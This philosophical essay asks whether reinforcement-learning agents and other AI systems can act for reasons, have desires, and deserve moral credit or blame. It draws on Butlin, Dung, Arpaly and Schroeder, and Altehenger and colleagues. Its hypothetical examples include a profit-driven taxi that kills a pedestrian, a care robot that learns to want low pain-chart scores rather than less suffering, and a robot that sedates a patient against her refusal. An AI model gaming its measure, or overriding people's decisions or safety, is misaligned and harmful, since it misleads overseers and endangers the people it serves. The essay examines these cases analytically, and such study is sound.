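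Butlin contrasts AlexNet with DQN, a system that learned to play Atari video games about as well as people do. DQN receives the screen image and the change in the score, but nobody tells it which move was correct. Its move also affects what appears on the screen next. A move that scores nothing now may be the only way to reach a part of the game with many points, so DQN has to learn which moves are worth making for what they lead to. AlexNet doesn't have this problem, because the label it gives one picture has no effect on which picture comes next.

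Butlin proposes that something is an agent if and only if it produces some of its outputs selectively in response to inputs, through a process that includes learning and is sensitive to instrumental value. A process is sensitive to instrumental value if it is influenced by information about how outputs change later inputs and functions to promote some form of feedback, such as reward, over a whole episode. A robot programmed to take the shortest path through one maze doesn't qualify, because it has learned nothing. Nor does a program that learns which of several slot machines pays best, because its choices don't change the situation it faces next. Butlin also intends this as an account of goals, since he holds that all agents, and only agents, have them.

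Butlin's account makes agency depend on a system's history. Engineers could record what DQN does in every situation and use supervised learning to train a second network to copy it. The copy would play exactly as DQN does, but Butlin denies that it would be an agent, because nothing in its own training was sensitive to the effects of its moves. DQN would remain an agent even if its engineers stopped it from learning anything more. Butlin also accepts that a perfect replica of an adult human, formed by chance in a swamp, would not be an agent at first.

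That is a real problem, since the replica would make plans and carry them out like anyone else. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) avoids it by instead defining agency as the ability to model what would happen if one acted in various ways. The replica would have this ability from the start, but a model-free learner such as DQN, which Butlin counts as an agent, may not have it. The choice between these accounts may matter less for moral credit than it seems, because a system that can't represent the effects of its actions is a poor candidate for credit whether or not we call it an agent.

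In 2022, Butlin argued that a network trained only to predict the next word isn't an agent, because its predictions during training don't affect the text it sees next. That argument doesn't apply to newer language models that have also had reinforcement learning on long tasks, where their commands affect what they read next. These models seem to meet Butlin's conditions.

### Two agents that open a door

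Having a goal is still a long way from having a good one. Suppose an agent in a grid can walk to some fruit and take it on step 2, for a reward of 10. Alternatively, it can walk to a locked door, open it on step 2 to release a trapped character, and reach the fruit on step 5. Each step after the first reduces the value of a reward by a factor of 0.9. If *w* is the reward for releasing the character, the two routes are worth:

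direct route = 0.9 × 10 = 9

detour = 0.9*w* + 0.9⁴ × 10 ≈ 0.9*w* + 6.56

Opening the door is the agent's best option only if *w* is greater than about 2.71. If the designers set *w* at 3, the detour is worth about 9.26, and a well-trained agent opens the door. We will call this agent the door agent.

Now suppose that another agent, the gate agent, gets no reward for releasing the character, so *w* is 0. But in its grid the freed character opens a gate, and the agent can reach the fruit behind it, worth 20, on step 5. The detour is worth 0.9⁴ × 20, or about 13.12, so the gate agent opens the door too. Someone who watched only the first two steps could not tell the agents apart.

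The gate agent resembles Kant's grocer, since it helps because helping brings it more reward. It is also the more dependable helper. If the fruit on the direct route were worth 12 instead of 10, the direct route would be worth 10.8. The gate agent would still open the door, but the door agent would not, because its detour leads to the same fruit and would be worth only about 10.57. A slightly larger piece of fruit could therefore stop the door agent from helping, even though it has the better claim to be helping for the character's sake.

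Whether either agent has anything we could call a reason depends on how it chooses. The model-free versions rely on stored values, which they can correct by temporal-difference learning. Butlin gives the formula:

error = R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here Q(s, a) is the stored value of the action just taken, R is the reward that followed, γ is the discount factor, and Q(s′, a′) is the stored value of the best action in the new situation. Suppose a model-free gate agent starts with every value at zero, repeatedly takes the detour, and corrects the whole error each time. The first time it reaches the fruit, its last move gets a value of 20. On the next run, the move before that gets 18, which is 0.9 times 20, and on the run after that the preceding move gets 16.2. Opening the door doesn't get a value until the fourth run, when it gets 14.58, and the first step towards the door doesn't get one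 until the fifth, when it gets 13.12.

This agent never needs to store the fact that opening the door frees the character, or that the character opens the gate. These facts explain why the number is 14.58, but the agent has only the number. The model-free door agent also has only a number. Its value for opening the door is 10.29, of which 3 came from the release and 7.29 from the fruit, but nothing in the stored value separates the two. The agents differ in their numbers and in how they got them, but neither represents what opening the door does for anyone.

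Model-based versions of the two agents can represent the character's freedom. Butlin describes a simple method called R-Max, in which the system keeps one table of the situations it expects to follow each action and another of the rewards it expects in each situation. It calculates the total expected reward of every possible sequence of actions over a fixed number of steps, then begins the sequence with the highest total. A model-based door agent's tables would include the prediction that opening the door leads to a situation in which the character is free, with a reward of 3 for getting there. A model-based gate agent's tables would include the same prediction but no reward for the release, since its reward of 20 comes later, with the fruit. The character's freedom is one of the door agent's goals, but only a means to fruit for the gate agent.

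These agents behave differently when the facts change. If the gate rusts shut and the model-based gate agent learns of it, the agent recalculates and heads for the nearby fruit. A model-free gate agent would keep opening the door until several attempts had brought less reward than expected and lowered its stored values. If all the fruit disappeared, a model-based door agent could still gain reward by releasing the character, but a model-based gate agent could not.

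The distinction is less clear in large neural networks. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a chess network that proposes a move instantly may be relying on learned behaviour that amounts to a kind of implicit planning. So a network trained with a model-free method may still represent something about the consequences of its moves.

### Whether the reason belongs to the agent

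Butlin's second step concerns systems that search forward in this way. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), he argues that they are capable of something we can reasonably call action for reasons, because they represent and act on "facts which count in favour of their actions, given their goals" (quoted by the philosopher Leonard Dung). The model-based gate agent fits this description well. The freed character will open the gate, and this fact counts in favour of opening the door, given the agent's goal of getting fruit. The agent represents this fact and would do something else if it stopped predicting it.

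We could also say that the model-free door agent opens the door in order to free the character, but this would be true only as a claim about its past. Opening the door became its policy because the designers had attached a reward to the release. Butlin compares goals of this kind with biological functions. On a common view in the philosophy of biology, the heart's function is to pump blood because natural selection preserved hearts because they pumped blood. Similarly, learning preserves some of a system's dispositions because of what they led to. Butlin distinguishes having a goal in his sense from having a goal in mind.

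The same statement is also true of the model-based door agent's present state. The agent predicts that opening the door will free the character, and it has a stored value for that outcome. If the designers deleted their reward function after training, the agent would still have its tables and go on opening doors. Its reason is therefore a state of the agent, although it learned that value from the designers' function. Whether that origin should reduce the credit it deserves is a separate problem. Having its own stored values makes the trained agent a little more like an animal. Haas notes that researchers design rewards to communicate what they want a system to achieve, but animals have no outside scorer and must somehow assign rewards to what they sense.

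Even when an agent acts for a reason of its own, it may be hard to say what that reason is. Suppose that every door in training had a character trapped behind it, and the agent received a reward of 3 whenever it opened a door and the character went free. Because the door's opening and the character's release always happened together, nothing in the agent's experience shows which one earned the reward. A simple table stores a number for each whole situation, so it doesn't show which one the agent values either. A network that had learned to pick out features might have come to value open doors, and it would then open an empty cell just as readily. In that case, we would be wrong to say that it acted because someone was trapped.

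The boundary of the agent is also partly a matter of choice. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that any measurement of a system's agency must be relative to a frame of reference. If they are right, whether the reward function is part of the agent depends on whether we draw the boundary around the policy alone or around the whole training set-up. But some boundaries are still better than others for deciding about credit. When we ask why the door opened, we want to know what guided the choice at the time, and a reward function that the designers had already deleted can't have guided it.

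### How much more acting for a reason might take

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung thinks Butlin has shown less than he claims. Dung measures agency along five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without help, and intentionality is the ability to act for reasons. A system can do well on one dimension and badly on another, so it may be pointless to ask which of two systems has more agency overall. The model-based gate agent moves without prompting, learns about its surroundings and plans a few steps ahead, but its efficacy is low because it acts only in a virtual world. A chatbot that only answers questions has no efficacy on Dung's account, since it just produces text for people to act on. It also does nothing until someone types a prompt.

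Dung objects that predicting outcomes and choosing the best one already counts as goal-directedness. He calls it goal-directed control and doesn't think it is enough for acting for a reason. When someone reaches for a cup, her brain represents movements and their likely results. She can't reflect on these representations or experience them, and we wouldn't call them her reasons. Her reason is that she wants some tea. The gate agent's tables might be more like the calculations that guide her arm than like her wish for tea.

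Dung therefore looks for reasons that belong to the system itself. He proposes that a system can act for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons as reasons, endorsing some and revising others. He considers these two conditions sufficient together, but leaves open whether a system could have its own reasons in some simpler way. He also assumes that a system could meet both conditions without being conscious, which he admits is controversial.

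Dung adopts Albert Newen and Tobias Starzak's account of beliefs as informational states that are sufficiently separate from motivational states and can combine with different ones. Beliefs must also have some internal structure, usually with parts that stand for objects or properties, and the system must be able to group new information with old information about the same kind of thing and adjust its beliefs in response to evidence. An agent using R-Max does well on the first requirement, because an engineer could replace its table of rewards without changing its predictions, but it does badly on the others. If each situation is just one row in a table, no part of the row stands for the door or the character, and the agent cannot apply what it learns at one door to the next. A system with a richer model could do better, and Dung thinks it conceivable that some present or near-future model-based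 systems have beliefs in this sense.

Moral worth probably does not require reflection on one's reasons. Huck Finn can reflect on his reasons, but when he does, he condemns the one that moves him. If Arpaly is right that he deserves credit, an agent can act for a reason without endorsing it. A toddler who brings her teddy to her crying brother may not be able to think about her reasons, but she still seems to have them.

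Dung's worry about ownership is harder to dismiss. Huck's impression that Jim is a person affects much more than whether he turns Jim in, since it also leads him to apologize to Jim. That is a large part of why it seems to be Huck's own reason and not a reflex. The door agent's prediction that the character will go free affects only which way the agent walks. The agent has little else for it to affect, so it is hard to say whether the reason belongs to the whole agent or just to its planning procedure.

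Language models can discuss reasons at length, compare them and revise their conclusions, but it is often unclear how this relates to their behaviour. *Against Coercion* (2026) notes that a language model can analyse a problem deeply in text while doing nothing about it, whereas every animal capable of rational planning can also start to act. The paper nonetheless holds that weak responsiveness to reasons is enough for agency, and that current models arguably have some. It argues that a model couldn't handle demanding conversations unless it kept track of what its users want and why, and that a system that can respond to other people's reasons could presumably respond to its own.

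That last step is too quick. A con man keeps track of his victim's reasons. He knows that she is lonely and worried about money, and uses both facts to plan what he says next. Her loneliness gives him a reason to act only because it makes her easier to rob. A model that had learned to keep users satisfied might track their needs in a similar way, as the gate agent tracks the trapped character. It would still be acting for reasons, but not for the ones that make helping right.

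### The argument that machines cannot act for the right reasons

The best-known denial that machines could act for the right reasons comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without further instructions from a person. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, offer two objections to such weapons. One is that moral judgment can't be reduced to rules that a machine could follow. The other would apply even if machines made moral decisions as well as people do. It runs roughly as follows:

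1. Anyone who decides matters of life and death in war should do so for the right reasons.
2. To act for a reason, an agent must have certain attitudes. On one view these are a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. On others, the agent must believe that some fact counts in favour of acting, or the fact must strike the agent as important when it thinks about what to do.
3. Machines can't have such attitudes.
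4. So machines can't decide matters of life and death for the right reasons, and there is a serious moral objection to letting them decide.

To support the first premise, they imagine a sociopathic soldier who fights in a just war. He obeys every rule about whom he may attack and how much force he may use, but other people's suffering gives him no reason to do or avoid anything. He joined up because he likes following orders. They argue that if sending such a man to war would be troubling, sending a machine should be just as troubling.

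Several replies concern only whether armies should use these weapons. Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, points out that the objection would also count against driverless cars, which must sometimes make life-and-death decisions. He adds that just war theory has traditionally demanded the right intention from those who start a war, not from every soldier in every act. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) defends a preference for weapons that can't act for the wrong reasons over soldiers who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right ones. All of this could be true of machines that deserve no credit for anything. The last reply depends on the claim that machines can't act for the wrong reasons.

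The second and third premises are the important ones for moral credit, and the sociopathic soldier doesn't support them. He acts for reasons, since he spares civilians because his orders require it, but he doesn't respond to moral reasons. The comparison therefore shows how a machine could do the right thing and earn no credit, but it doesn't support the claim that machines never act for reasons. A machine could resemble the soldier because it did act for reasons, as the gate agent seems to.

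The third premise is much less secure than it was in 2015. *Artificial Persons* (2026) lists several philosophers who have since argued that machines may have the attitudes in question. Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein argue that AI systems may satisfy key conditions that prominent accounts set for representation and for dispositions to act. Semler goes further and argues that AI systems may have moral concepts and respond to moral reasons. Christian List follows Dennett in holding that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them is a good way to understand and predict what it does.

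Dennett's standard makes it fairly easy for a system to count as having attitudes. It allows us to say that a chess program wants to capture its opponent's queen, because thinking of it this way helps us play against it. But we could also predict the gate agent's behaviour quite well by saying that it wants to free the character, at least until someone moves the fruit. If an attribution only had to be useful in a narrow range of cases, the grocer would count as honest. A sensible version of Dennett's view would have to compare predictions across many situations, including ones in which the kind act is not the profitable one.

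How machines respond to criticism might be a better sign. *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, published in The Gradient, argues that useful military robots would have to tell combatants from non-combatants, and that since they are certain to make mistakes, they should also be able to interpret people's blame and respond to it. A robot that could do this would do more than follow fixed rules. But it might treat blame only as a penalty to avoid, in which case it would spare civilians for much the same reason as the sociopathic soldier.

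The remaining dispute over the argument is about how rich the attitudes in its second premise must be. If an agent needs only to represent a fact and choose an action because of how that fact bears on its goals, some machines already act for reasons. If the agent must hold the fact before its mind and feel its importance, perhaps none do. Purves and his colleagues take the richer view. They say their objection can be put in Markovits's terms, since a machine would never act for the reasons that make its action right. But Markovits's condition requires only that the agent's reasons match the justifying ones. It gives the richer view no particular support because it doesn't say how an agent must represent a reason.

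Even on the modest view, an agent can act for reasons without acting for moral ones. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) similarly treats free will as necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility. It defines free will as the capacity for intentional agency, choice and control over one's actions, and holds that a responsible agent must also be capable of moral thought.

### Whether a reward can be a moral reason

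A designer might hope to close this gap by rewarding a system for acting morally. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik ask what a reward would have to be for that to work. They consider that a positive reward could be a reason for an action or a measure of how good the action is in some respect.

If we take rewards to be reasons, the door agent's reason for opening the door is that doing so yields a reward of 3. Knoks and Slavkovik see two problems with this. There are usually several reasons for and against an action, but the agent receives only one number. Reasons also seem to be of different kinds, so we should expect them to be more than numbers that can always be added up. In their example, you must choose between keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner and saving a drowning child. You should save the child, but the promise still explains why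 you feel you ought to apologize to your friend afterwards. A single total for saving the child would not explain the apology.

A further difficulty for moral worth is that opening the door would be right because someone is trapped, not because it yields 3. An agent that opened the door because of the 3 would be acting for the grocer's sort of reason, even if its designers had intended the 3 as a moral reward. One could reply that a model-based door agent doesn't pursue the number, just as someone who cares twice as much about her sister as about her car isn't trying to collect units of caring. The number only measures how much the character's freedom counts in the agent's choice. This reply seems right for an agent whose model includes doors and characters but not its own reward. Whether a stored reward of this kind amounts to wanting the character to be free depends on what desires are.

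If rewards measure goodness instead, a single number is again inadequate, because it can record only the balance of good and bad. Going for a run, for example, may be good for your health but unpleasant at the time. So Knoks and Slavkovik recommend giving morality its own reward function, separate from the one for the agent's other goals. A model-free door agent built this way would store two values for opening the door, 3 for the release and 7.29 for the fruit, instead of a total of 10.29. We could then see how much the release had contributed to its choice.

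Knoks and Slavkovik use this recommendation to criticize an experiment in which Noothigattu and colleagues tried to teach ethical behaviour to a system playing Pac-Man. Under the ordinary scoring, the system gained 10 points for each dot it ate and 200 for eating a scared ghost, and lost 500 if it ran into any other ghost. The researchers then gave it demonstrations in which Pac-Man left the ghosts alone, and from these it inferred a second set of rewards, in which eating ghosts had a weight of about −0.97. Another algorithm switched between the policy for winning and the policy based on the demonstrations. But the second set of rewards also covered eating dots and finishing the game, so it mixed points with the supposed moral penalties. Knoks and Slavkovik conclude that no part of the system represents morality alone, and that we can't really call its actions morally right or wrong by its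 own standard.

They prefer the work of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, who give each value its own reward function and rank the values by importance. The agent does as well as it can on the highest value before turning to the next. Separate functions at least allow for different moral reasons, but the ranking is fixed, and moral reasons don't seem to have a fixed order. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet someone for dinner. But if the child only risks a grazed knee and the promise was to drive a friend to hospital, keeping the promise matters more. An agent that always ranked safety above promises would still stay with the child.

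## Good will as desire, and whether a machine can have it

A separate reward for each moral value would show how much a character's freedom counted in an agent's choice, but not whether the agent wanted the character to be free. Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder hold that credit depends on what the agent wants. Their *In Praise of Desire* (2014) argues that having a good will consists in wanting the right things, and that wanting something consists in having a learning system that treats it as a reward. These claims are to some extent independent, as Hurka (2014) notes in *Many Faces of Virtue*, so someone could accept the first and reject the second. The second claim suggests that some machines could meet the standard for good will set by the first.

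### Wanting the right things

An intrinsic desire is a desire for something for its own sake. A mother who wants money for her son's operation desires the money only as a means, but she desires his health intrinsically. On Arpaly and Schroeder's account, people have complete good will if they intrinsically desire the right or the good, correctly conceptualized, and partial good will if they desire some part of it. How much good will they have depends on how strong the desire is, as Koi explains in *Review of In Praise of Desire*.

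A right action earns credit to the extent that it manifests good will, which requires that the good will rationalize the action. Roughly, a desire rationalizes an action if, given what the agent believes, the action is a good way to satisfy the desire. The agent must also act because the desire rationalizes the action. Suppose a man wants his elderly neighbour to be safe, and worrying about her makes him so clumsy that he drops a tray. The noise scares a burglar away from her door. His good will caused the rescue, but he didn't drop the tray in order to protect her, so he earns no credit.

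Blame works in much the same way. People are blameworthy for a wrong action if it manifests ill will, which is an intrinsic desire for the wrong or the bad, or moral indifference, which is a lack of good will. Arpaly and Schroeder also allow praise for reverse moral indifference, which is a lack of ill will. Suppose prison guards amuse themselves by humiliating the inmates, and one guard never joins in because it doesn't appeal to him. Even if he has no particular concern for the inmates, it is to his credit that he doesn't want to see them humiliated. A review of *In Praise of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews omits this ground for praise and calls the account asymmetrical, because praise requires good will whereas indifference is enough for blame.

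None of this requires the agent to deliberate. Arpaly and Schroeder argue that deliberation is itself an action, so if acting for a reason always required deliberating first, nobody could begin. The Notre Dame reviewer finds this inconclusive, since opponents of a regress argument can usually find some way to avoid its conclusion. If the argument works, it is another reason, besides Huck's case, to think that a machine wouldn't have to reflect on its reasons to earn credit.

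### What it is to want something

Many philosophers identify a desire with a disposition to act. Warren Quinn objected by imagining a man who turns on every radio he comes across. The man gets no pleasure from this and can't say why he does it. He has the disposition, but he doesn't seem to want the radios to be on.

*The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober, 2024) explains how Arpaly and Schroeder avoid this problem. They look for whatever in the brain produces the effects we associate with wanting, and conclude that it is the reward system, which in humans and other mammals relies on dopamine. On their theory, to desire something intrinsically is to have a reward system in which representing that thing makes a positive learning signal more likely.

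In their example, Juan is learning to dance. His partner steps towards him, he steps back to match her, and she smiles. If his brain responds to the smile with a learning signal, the signal strengthens the connection between seeing her approach and stepping back, so he is more likely to step back next time. The smile is a reward for him, probably because it shows her approval, which he desires intrinsically. He still wants approval when he is asleep, because his brain would respond to it this way if he woke up and got some.

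On this theory, actions and feelings are typical effects of desires but not parts of them. Addicts, for example, can badly want a drug they neither enjoy nor expect to enjoy. A machine could therefore want things without feeling anything.

### Desire in an actor-critic system

One common design in reinforcement learning looks a lot like Juan's reward system. An actor-critic system has an actor, which chooses what to do, and a critic, which predicts how much reward will follow. After each action, the system calculates one number and uses it to train both parts:

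error = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

This is the temporal-difference error again, but it uses the critic's predictions before and after the action, V(s) and V(s′), instead of stored action values. If the error is positive, things have gone better than the critic predicted, so the critic raises its prediction for the earlier state and the actor becomes more likely to choose the same action there.

An actor-critic version of the door agent learns in a grid where releasing the trapped character brings a reward of 3 and ends the run. The critic initially predicts no reward in front of the closed door, so when the agent first happens to open it, the prediction error is 3. If the critic corrects half of each error, its prediction rises to 1.5, and the next two errors are 1.5 and 0.75. The actor becomes more likely to open the door until the critic predicts the reward almost exactly and learning effectively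 stops.

Dopamine seems to work in a similar way. Pober describes a 1992 experiment by Schultz and colleagues, in which monkeys received apple juice if they pressed the left of two levers when a light blinked. In early trials, activity in their dopamine system rose when the juice arrived. Once they had learned the task, it rose when the light blinked instead. The formula gives the same pattern. If the juice is worth 1 and we ignore discounting, the error is 1 when the light blinks, because there is no reward yet but the prediction rises from 0 to 1. When the juice arrives, the error is 0, because the reward is 1 but the prediction falls from 1 to 0.

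Tan (2019) argues in *Can Machines Have Desires?* that, on the reward theory, actor-critic systems can have desires even without emotions or any disposition to move a body, provided they can represent the things that reward them. Having an actor and a critic is therefore not enough, and many systems may not meet the representation condition. Juan's learning signal comes from his own perception of the smile. But in a typical virtual environment, the game's program checks whether the character is free and sends the agent a reward of 3, so the agent need not represent the release at all. Engineers could fix this by making the reward depend on the system's own classification of what it sees.

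Developers also often stop training a system before they release it, and they may discard the critic, which they needed only for training. The released system no longer produces a learning signal, so on the reward theory it doesn't want anything, even if it opens every door it comes to. But if a man lost the ability to learn from rewards and still visited his sick mother every day, we would hesitate to say that he had stopped wanting her to get better. Arpaly and Schroeder could reply that learning and motivation go together in people, since Parkinson's disease damages the dopamine system and also reduces patients' motivation. But engineers can easily separate the two in a machine.

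Philosophers also disagree about which part of the system the desire belongs to. Arpaly and Schroeder identify desires with the response to rewards received, whereas Pober identifies them with the prediction of reward. In Pober's examples, Marge expects to hate frog legs, tries them out of politeness and loves them. Homer's mouth waters at the sight of a chocolate bar he loved as a child, but he bites into it and finds it far too sweet. On Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, Marge wanted frog legs all along and Homer didn't want the chocolate. They can say that Marge and Homer were mistaken about what they wanted. Perhaps Marge wanted anything that tastes like chicken and didn't know that frog legs do. But it is more natural to say that Homer wanted the chocolate until he tasted it.

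Pober's main argument is that desires move people to get things, so they must be active before people get them, and the response to a received reward comes too late to be a desire. Arpaly and Schroeder had already considered and rejected identifying desires with predictions, because predictions are true or false and desires are neither. Pober thinks this objection relies on a mistaken conception of desire. If he is right, an actor-critic system's desires depend on what its critic has learned to predict.

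This would make it harder for designers to know what a system wants. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, an online forum post, also treats desires as learned values. It compares the process that updates them to a simple-minded demon that doesn't understand what the desires are about and edits them by rules of thumb whenever they conflict with the reward signal. Such a process could easily leave the door agent wanting doors to be open rather than characters to be free.

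Other critics doubt that the science of reward can tell us what desire is. In an earlier book, *Three Faces of Desire*, Schroeder reasoned that being rewarded is being given something one desires, so a theory of reward would also reveal the nature of desire. Katz objects in a review of the book that this confuses two senses of "reward". In the ordinary sense, people get rewards for something they have done or worked towards, and rewards change what they do later because they consciously expect more. In the technical sense, a reward only has to trigger a certain kind of learning. If Katz is right, calling something a reward doesn't show that the system receiving it wants it.

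The Notre Dame reviewer suspects that only some desires are states of the reward system. Others might come from judgments about what would be best, and rely on the reward system only to turn them into action. As evidence, the reviewer uses an example about addiction. Most of us would think even worse of a parent who left small children in a freezing car overnight to watch a football match than of one who did it to take cocaine. Arpaly and Schroeder explain the difference by saying that the addict's desire is weaker than the behaviour suggests, because habit and exaggerated cravings also drive it. The reviewer thinks the desire may really be that strong and may overwhelm the parent's self-control, which seems to depend on a different system in the brain. Even if the reviewer is right, a machine could have the simpler desires that are states of a reward system, and those might be enough for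 some good will.

### A ruthless driver and a ruthless taxi

Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, apply Arpaly and Schroeder's account to AI systems that already exist or probably soon will. They argue that some of these systems can be blameworthy in the attributability sense, so it is fitting to judge them negatively and disapprove of what they do. This kind of blame need not involve resentment, and it doesn't justify punishment. Altehenger and Menges separately consider what the point of blaming a machine would be.

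Their main example is a pair of taxi drivers. Travis is human and cares only about profit. He has learned that breaking traffic rules is profitable when nobody is watching. One night, he sees a man lying in a long, narrow lane. He can't drive around him, and stopping or turning back would take time. His passengers are deep in conversation and nobody else is there, so he runs the man over. Tesber, a self-driving taxi whose main goal is also to maximize profit, detects a man in the same situation, infers that running him over is the most efficient option, and does so. If Travis is blameworthy because he is indifferent to moral considerations, Tesber seems to be blameworthy too.

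Some people would say that Tesber is indifferent only in a metaphorical sense. Altehenger and colleagues reply with an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent is blameworthy for what it does if its lack of an intrinsic desire for the right or the good, or for part of it, explains its behaviour by rationalizing it.
2. A system like Tesber can have intrinsic desires.
3. Tesber has no intrinsic desire to avoid killing people, which is part of the right.
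4. The lack of this desire explains why Tesber ran the man over.
5. So Tesber is blameworthy for running him over.

Altehenger and colleagues take the first premise from Arpaly and Schroeder without fully defending it. Rival accounts identify caring with emotional dispositions, or with states closely connected to judgments about what one should do, and Altehenger and colleagues don't want to assume that machines have either.

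They defend the second premise under several theories of desire. If desiring something means being disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about, Tesber wants profit. Tesber can't express beliefs in language, but if that meant it had none, infants and most animals would have no beliefs either, and so no desires. If desires are states with the function of causing such behaviour, learning or a designer's intentions could give a machine's states that function. On the reward theory, Tesber wants profit if representing profit produces a signal that strengthens whatever led to it.

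Theories that tie desire to feeling are less favourable to machine desire. Smithies argues in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire* that to want something is to be disposed to feel pleasure in it when one imagines it. Altehenger and colleagues reply to theories of this general kind that nobody knows which physical or functional properties feelings require, so we can't rule out that machines have them. This reply is weak because it shows only that Tesber might have desires. The case for machine desire is much stronger if desires don't require feelings.

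The fourth premise is the most delicate. We can say that the crops failed because the rains didn't come, but not that they failed because aliens didn't bring eternal life to every creature on Earth, even though either event would have saved the crops. Arpaly and Schroeder explain that an absence explains something only if the missing thing would have made a difference in nearby possible worlds, meaning situations that could easily have come about. Rain could easily have come. Altehenger and colleagues argue that Tesber could just as easily have had a desire to avoid killing people, which would have made it stop. Its designers could have given it that desire, or it could have learned it in the right environment.

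They use the same point to answer the objection that the account would make dogs and toddlers blameworthy. Biology prevents them from having such sophisticated desires, so the lack of those desires doesn't explain what they do. And if the account did make them blameworthy, it would be only in the attributability sense, which is less troubling. Altehenger and colleagues give the same reply to people who find it absurd to blame a machine. They add that if the conclusion really were absurd, that would be an interesting reason to reject either Arpaly and Schroeder's account or some standard theories of desire.

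Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä object that engineers choose a robot's character, so the robot resembles a person manipulated into wanting bad things. Altehenger and colleagues reply that this may make it unfair to punish the robot but doesn't make it any less ruthless, just as Travis would still be ruthless if evil neuroscientists had made him that way. This fits Koi's observation that the reward theory provides no way to distinguish authentic desires from inauthentic ones, although Koi counts it as a worry about the theory. Altehenger and colleagues also reject Carissa Véliz's view that a quality of will requires sentience, but they don't discuss it in detail.

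The comparison between the drivers is persuasive partly because the two stories use almost the same words. We assume that Travis knows what it is like to be hurt and disregards it. A machine that "detects a man" might know that the man can be injured, or it might only have matched a shape to a category called "pedestrian" that has no effect on its route. A machine of the second kind would be just as dangerous, but less clearly ruthless.

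### From blame to praise

Altehenger and colleagues think that machines can show good will too. They imagine a healthcare robot that intrinsically desires to relieve suffering and acts on that desire, and they credit it with partial good will. This example requires much more than Tesber's because the robot has to want the suffering to stop, whereas Tesber has to want only profit.

The premise about explanation makes the gap smaller. Suppose engineers know how to make a taxi avoid human shapes, but not how to make one want people not to die. Tesber might then easily have stopped for the man, but not out of a desire to avoid killing him. A taxi with that desire would be about as remote a possibility as the aliens, so the lack of the desire wouldn't explain what Tesber did. The argument for blame therefore assumes that engineers could easily have built a machine with some good will, while praise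 requires that they actually built one.

A machine can't earn praise for reverse moral indifference, or a lack of ill will, merely because its designers could have given it ill will. If the designers' options counted as nearby possibilities, a taxi would seem to earn some credit every time it drove safely past a crowd, because they could have given it a desire to kill people, and it would then have driven into the crowd. The prison guard seems different because he could have acquired a taste for humiliating people himself, just by working where he does. Perhaps only desires an agent could have acquired in this way should count. But in that case, Tesber is blameworthy only if it could have learned to care about the man, not merely if someone could have programmed it to care.

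### Wanting it under the right concept

A machine can want something good without having good will, because it may think of that thing in the wrong way. The Notre Dame reviewer illustrates this with Huck Finn. Arpaly and Schroeder credit Huck with an intrinsic desire that everybody be treated with respect, which in this case means saving Jim from slavery. If Huck had just wanted never to turn in a friend, he would have done the same thing but earned no credit, since a friend might be planning something dreadful that the authorities could prevent.

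In keeping with the de re view, the right concept picks out what actually makes the action right. It is not the concept of rightness, since Huck thinks he is doing wrong. Hurka points out that moral theories disagree about what makes actions right. If act utilitarianism is true, complete good will is a desire to maximize happiness, thought of as maximizing happiness. Someone who wanted to obey a prophet whose commands all happened to maximize happiness would not have good will. Arpaly attributes moral worth to a tight relationship between the content of a motive and morality, which the follower's motive lacks however reliable the prophet is.

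Suppose a hospital trains a robot to reduce patients' pain, and rewards it when the score on the pain chart falls. The robot brings painkillers, adjusts pillows and calls nurses. It may have learned to want low scores, in which case it would be satisfied if a nurse wrote 2 on the chart of a patient who was still groaning. To have even partial good will, it must want the patient to suffer less, and it must represent suffering as distinct from the score that measures it. It wouldn't also need to think that suffering is bad, or that relieving it is a duty. How a system trained in a simulated world could acquire such a representation of suffering is a further problem.

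Wanting people not to suffer is probably enough for partial good will, though this depends on which moral theory is true. Arpaly and Schroeder count a desire as partial good will if it is a desire to do something we have a moral reason to do, even if other reasons sometimes outweigh that one. Their examples include relieving suffering, telling the truth and distributing goods equally. *Moral Worth and Normative Ethics* argues that morality involves at least two important factors, one of which is wellbeing, and uses the moral worth of altruistic actions as evidence. If so, the robot's desire is directed at part of what makes helping right. A strict Kantian might say that respect for persons makes helping right, and that a robot with no idea of respect therefore doesn't have a desire directed at what makes helping right.

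Pober describes what Arpaly and Schroeder call realizer desires, in which someone wants a particular thing as an instance of a kind of thing she wants intrinsically. If the robot wants one patient, Mrs Meyer, not to suffer because it wants people not to suffer, it has partial good will towards her. The case is harder if it cares about her pain but not about the same pain in another patient. Helping her is right because she is suffering, not because she is Mrs Meyer, and the robot does want her suffering to stop. A father who comforts his daughter still seems to deserve some credit even if he would do nothing for anyone else's. The robot could deserve some too, although its narrow concern would count against it if it ignored the other patient.

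A broader desire to relieve suffering could also lead the robot to do wrong. If that is its only desire, it may sedate a patient who has clearly refused sedation. Its concern for her suffering would be real, but it would be blameworthy by the same standard as Tesber, because it has no desire to respect her decision. The robot could therefore earn credit for one action and blame for another, both because it wants only to relieve suffering.

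### Indifferent, or outside moral assessment

A wasp that stings a child has no concern for the child, but it isn't ruthless. Some machines may similarly be outside moral assessment rather than indifferent. Tal and Tierney hold that people who can't understand moral requirements are not to blame for violating them. If the same is true of machines, Tesber would be to blame only if it could understand why it shouldn't run people over.

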